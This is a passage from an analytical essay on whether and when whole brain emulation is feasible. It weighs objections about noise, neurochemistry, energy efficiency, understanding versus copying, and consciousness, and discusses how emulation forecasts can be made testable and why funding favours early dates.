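However, noise justifies leaving out only details that change quickly and at random. The type of receptor at a synapse does not change that way, and a chemical tag on a protein can persist long after the signal that caused it. Such details can affect behaviour reliably, so modellers have to find them and add them to $X$. The argument from noise shows that an atom-by-atom copy is unnecessary, but not that a wiring diagram is enough.

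In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores argues that analogue noise is useful in the brain and that digital imitations of it may be inadequate. His main evidence is a 1991 experiment by A. F. Murray, in which an artificial network learned to classify vowels. Noise of around 20% on the network's connections and activities improved learning, while limiting the precision of its numbers made learning worse. But a digital program can also add random noise, and it can make its rounding errors as small as necessary. At 16 bits, neighbouring values differ by only 0.0015% of the range, which is tiny compared with 20% noise. Meeting this objection might take a little more computing, but it would hardly change a forecast date.

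### Mandelbaum on what the wiring leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, thinks the relevant detail lies too deep for emulation to arrive soon. His argument has five steps:

1. Emulation looks feasible within decades only because its supporters expect to copy the connectome and skip what lies below it.
2. A connectome leaves out hormones, neuropeptides, and substances such as serotonin and dopamine that modulate neurons.
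3. These substances change people's psychology. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome at all.
4. Therefore either the properties that make a mind work lie below the level of neurons, or consciousness depends on the biological material itself.
5. In the first case, builders must collect and understand far more than they planned to, and a molecule-for-molecule copy would be out of reach. In the second, a digital emulation might have no experiences.

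The second and third steps are well supported, including by the worm experiments on neuropeptides, but the first step misdescribes the forecasts. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had followed discussions of emulation for over three decades and that nearly everyone expected the connections alone to be insufficient. The 2008 roadmap supports his account, since two of the three levels of detail its workshop favoured include the state of a neuron's modulation.

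Mandelbaum also quotes Sandberg's 50% chance of emulation by 2064 without its condition, and attributes the estimate to the success of connectomics. The computing estimates in Sandberg's model already allow for some of the detail that Mandelbaum thinks would delay emulation.

Mandelbaum's own example of drugs also suggests that a model could work with more detail than a wiring diagram but less than a copy of every molecule. A pill changes the concentration of a substance across much of the brain, and its effects are similar enough between patients for doctors to prescribe it. A model might represent this with a few concentrations and a rule for how each type of cell responds to them. Measuring those responses for every type of cell would be a huge job, but it would not require locating individual molecules.

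If the objection is right, a forecast that relies on the connectome alone gives too early a date. Suppose the extra chemistry multiplies the computation by 1,000. At recent rates of improvement, arithmetic speed would take about 13 years to make up the difference, and memory bandwidth would take about 29. Researchers would also have to measure the chemistry, and there is no trend for forecasting how long that would take.

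### Chirimuuta's argument from energy

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, gives a reason in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) to expect that brains lack a convenient cut-off below which a model can ignore detail. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if people can run a formal description of it on a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically have, and if that description accounts for all the system's known abilities. A laptop meets both conditions, but she thinks a brain does not, because a model of electrical signals alone misses too many abilities and a model of all the chemistry would take too many resources to run.

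She argues that evolution had to produce brains that use little energy, and that the most energy-efficient way to signal is to exploit whatever properties the material already has. An arm that signals only "up" or "down" carries one bit. Counting every angle lets it carry far more, but the code then depends on how arms move and is hard to transfer to, say, a flag. Given the need to save energy, a brain could not waste its cells' capacity by ignoring most of their properties, so she expects no sharp boundary between the properties that matter for thinking and the rest.

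Noise limits this argument as well. If an observer can only tell apart angles that differ by at least 10 degrees, an arm that swings through 180 degrees has about 18 distinguishable positions, or 4.2 bits, which a computer can store in five binary digits. A brain needs fewer resources to run than a digital copy because it uses the properties of living cells, but this does not show that the copy is infeasible.

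Nobody has worked out how much more power an emulation would need than a brain. Chirimuuta quotes figures of about 17 watts for a brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, roughly 120,000 times as much. An emulation that needed 2 megawatts could run in one existing facility, but one that needed a billion times as much power as a brain would use 17 gigawatts, about the output of 17 large nuclear reactors. Chirimuuta herself calls for estimates of this kind, and acknowledges that neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a model can omit. She cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

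*Is the mind a program?*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, sets two conditions for a usable abstraction of the brain: it must be simple enough to run on a computer on Earth, and lower-level details must not interfere with it. Adding detail helps with the second condition but makes the first harder to meet. Anyone who relies on scale separation is assuming that some model meets both.

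If Chirimuuta is right, a digital human emulation will never arrive. Her case depends on how much emulation would require, which nobody has calculated, so forecasters should assign more probability to "never" rather than move their median back ten years. Sandberg's model leaves out obstacles of this sort.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes emulation as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". That is much of its appeal to forecasters, because nobody can say when neuroscientists will understand the brain. The objection is that every feasible copy leaves something out, and a builder has to understand what the parts do to decide which ones to omit.

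The history of neuroscience gives some support to these objections. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta discusses the reflex theory, which dominated in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Its supporters thought they could explain the whole brain as a set of arcs from sensation to movement, like the one behind the knee jerk. Critics at the time complained that this grossly underestimated the brain's complexity, and neuroscientists eventually replaced the theory with the idea that brains compute. Chirimuuta thinks the newer idea carries a similar risk. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, she warns that if we mistake an abstraction for the thing itself, whatever brains and computers have in common can come to seem like all that matters.

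She also argues that many results about the brain strictly hold only under controlled laboratory conditions. This matters for emulation because a rule fitted to a neuron in a slice of tissue may omit a property that is important only when the animal is awake and moving, and studying the slice would not reveal the omission.

The usual evidence that brains are hard to understand is a study of a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. It treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare each result with the truth.

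| Method | Result | The truth about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove each transistor in turn | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The five examples shown do not directly set it |
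| Look for pairs that switch together | Weak correlations, as in brains | Larger groups are strongly coordinated |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some real links between regions | Other inferred links were wrong or missing |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Matches to the clock and the read–write signal | These say little about how the chip processes information |

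Jonas and Kording conclude that current methods would not produce a real understanding of the brain even with unlimited data. They concede that brains differ from processors and that people should be careful about generalising.

This study matters for emulation mainly because hobbyists had copied the chip before Jonas and Kording analysed it. The hobbyists dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced its wiring, and their simulation was good enough to run the games. Jonas and Kording say they could not have written the paper without this "connectome". The chip therefore supports the claim that people can copy a system without working out its overall organisation from data.

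The chip could be copied because engineers knew how its transistors behaved before anyone photographed it. A transistor has three terminals and always responds to the same input in the same way. Neurons come in hundreds of types, behave partly at random, and have properties that nobody can yet determine from an image. Building an emulation doesn't require a theory of the whole brain, but it does require detailed knowledge of the parts.

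Modellers might find out by trial and error which details an emulation needs. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed an imitation game in a 2015 commentary, which Frégnac discusses. A trained observer sees recordings and tries to tell real brain tissue from the simulation, and modellers add a mechanism only if it makes a difference the observer could detect. Frégnac points out that some inhibition keeps a neuron silent without leaving a trace in its spikes, so an observer who sees only spikes could not tell an actively silenced cell from a resting one. The observer would also need recordings of voltages and inputs.

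This method can work without a theory, but it makes the date less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models lack between 2 and 15 mechanisms and that each takes three years to find and test. Finding them one after another would take 6 to 45 years. Parallel work would shorten the delay, but nobody will know how many mechanisms are missing until the models stop failing.

In a 2014 article in *Neuron*, the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, both then working in the Human Brain Project, asked whether simulating a brain function means understanding it. Jonas and Kording's study of a chip suggests that it doesn't, so a forecast date for emulation should not be read as a date for explaining the brain or curing its diseases. An emulation would help with both because researchers could experiment on it freely, but Jonas and Kording could do the same with the chip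 and still learned little.

Evers also argues that the brain to simulate is an "experienced" one, which its body and social surroundings constantly change. A copy of an adult's brain would already contain much of the effect of that experience in its synapses. A generic human model would have no such history, so its builders would have to provide one, perhaps by raising it in a virtual world. If it had to learn at a human pace, a model with adult abilities would arrive years later.

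### A working model, a mind or a surviving person

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us. He extended this objection even to a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could carry out the same steps by opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, and Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but lacks the brain's power to cause a mind.

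Functionalists reply that some simulations reproduce what they simulate. A simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculation does give the sum, and a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. They think a mind is like the calculation, because a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. The storm comparison assumes the disputed claim that minds are like wetness.

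The philosopher David Chalmers supports the functionalists with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond identically. The person's behaviour never changes, so at the end they still report vivid experiences. If the chips cannot support consciousness, it must either vanish with a single replacement or fade while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. The argument doesn't settle the matter, because someone who shares Searle's view can accept the fading.

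Theories of consciousness also differ in whether they suit emulation. Mandelbaum discusses two that do. One holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, the other when the state is available to many processes, such as speech and reasoning. A third, the biological theory, ties consciousness to the machinery of living brains.

Ned Block, who defends the biological theory of consciousness, cites experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Afterwards they can report three or four letters from any row the experimenter picks, but only three or four in total if the experimenter picks none. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters, and so that people experience more than they can report. Other philosophers dispute this reading. Mandelbaum does not endorse the biological theory but considers it a serious possibility. Technology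 Networks' *Brain Simulation Raises Questions* reports that Dudai and Evers also leave open whether consciousness needs biological matter or only the right organisation. A computer could be conscious only in the second case.

This dispute does not affect most emulation dates. It bears only on the roadmap's last two success criteria, which are producing a mind and continuing a particular person. The neuroscientists' median date of 2125 was for a model whose responses are indistinguishable from the original's, so Searle could accept that date and keep his objection. The biostasis practitioners' 62% estimate was for reviving a person, so his objection applies fully.

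The objection makes the date untestable for a forecast of that second kind. An accurate emulation of a woman named Anna would say that it was conscious and that it was Anna, whether or not either claim was true. Sandberg and Bostrom write that enough apparent success would be "persuasive evidence" that different physical systems can have the same mental states. That is too strong, because people who accept this view and people who reject it predict the same behaviour. If a forecast says that Anna will survive as an emulation by 2080, observers could check in 2080 whether an accurate emulation of her exists, but they would need an accepted theory of consciousness and identity to check whether it is conscious and is Anna.

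Mandelbaum tries to extend the problem to behaviour. He argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motives and do nothing. Hanson replies that an emulation by definition responds as the original would, and that employers never need to know whether their workers' motives are real. A commenter on his post objects that Mandelbaum meant a copy of the connectome alone, which would behave differently. If so, the copy fails as an emulation because it lacks the brain's chemistry, and anyone could detect the failure from its behaviour without a theory of consciousness.

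People who accept Searle's objection may still expect artificial minds from other hardware. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant causal processes. A duplicate would have to be a special physical device, so forecasts based on the speed of ordinary computers would not show when one could be built.

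### Dates that nothing could contradict

Nick Szabo says designers should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them, a rule he calls *falsifiable design*. He exempts only very predictable fields, and says a proposal that breaks the rule "should not be deemed credible for the purposes of any important decision".

Szabo was writing about designs, but the rule adapts easily to dates. A forecast should have:

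- an end point defined well enough for a critic to tell whether it has arrived;
- the conditions it depends on, such as a budget or a discovery;
- earlier milestones with their own dates;
- a result that would count against it before the final date.

| | Markram, 2009 | Sandberg, 2014 | Schons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | A digital human brain, with no measure of likeness | An emulation running in real time, with no test of its behaviour | A generic human model, with no pass mark |
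| Conditions | Data sharing, named only afterwards | Level of detail, budget, start of serious research | Funding, better recordings, a way to infer activity from structure |
| Dated milestones | None in the promise itself | None | Fly or fish by 2034, mouse in the 2030s |
| Result against it | No brain by 2019 | Almost none for decades | No fly or fish by 2034 |

Markram's claim was the easiest to refute, which is a strength, but he had a fallback if it failed. Frégnac quotes him as saying that, in the worst case, a failed model would at least show that its ingredients were not enough.

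Sandberg's model is the most open about its assumptions and the hardest to contradict. Counting the draws in which emulation never succeeds, it gives about a 2% chance of an emulation before 2040. If none exists by then, that will barely count against the model, which gives that outcome 98%, compared with 100% from someone who thinks emulation is impossible. Even if there is still none in 2064, an outcome to which the model gives 60%, the evidence would favour the sceptic by only 5 to 3. Probabilities for a scanned mouse or an emulated worm would let people start checking the model much sooner.

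Schons comes closest to meeting the standard. His conditions could become excuses, since he could blame any failure on funding that never arrived, but he estimates that the first emulation would cost about $100 million. If funders spend that much and nobody has emulated a fly or a larval zebrafish by 2034, his later dates lose most of their support. The test would be more precise if he named the score that such an emulation has to reach.

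### Why short dates attract money

Funding gives scientists little reason to publish such forecasts. Frégnac describes an "economy of promises", in which a project's promise becomes part of its justification, as if success were guaranteed. He says the practice appeared in nanotechnology, stem cells and synthetic biology before it reached brain science. Computing has an older example from 1955, when four founders of artificial intelligence proposed that ten people could make a significant advance towards simulating human intelligence in one summer.

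Forecast dates can be too early even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose a task will take 30 years and five teams estimate it independently, with typical errors of 10 years in either direction. The shortest estimate will be about 18 years on average, or about 15 with ten teams. A funder who prefers the fastest plan, or a journalist who reports the most striking date, will therefore tend to pick the largest underestimate.

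Defenders of bold goals answer that an early date attracts money and talent, which then make the date more realistic. Frégnac's own example of Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, gives this some support. He argues that chipmakers sustain this growth for commercial reasons and largely control its pace. Announcing a target can help make it come true when the people who announce it control the work. This may be partly true of brain mapping, because labs can use extra money to buy more microscopes. A target is much less likely to help with inferring the behaviour of neurons from their anatomy, because researchers do not yet know what they would need to spend the money on.

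Large projects can be worth funding even if they miss their goals. Frégnac expects the Human Brain Project's lasting results to be its shared infrastructure, its technology (some of it unforeseen), and scientists from different fields who have learned to work together. But he reports that the project absorbed most of Europe's supranational funding for brain science. A bold forecast may speed up the whole field if it attracts new money, but if it diverts existing money, other laboratories lose funding, including some that might have collected the data the models lacked.
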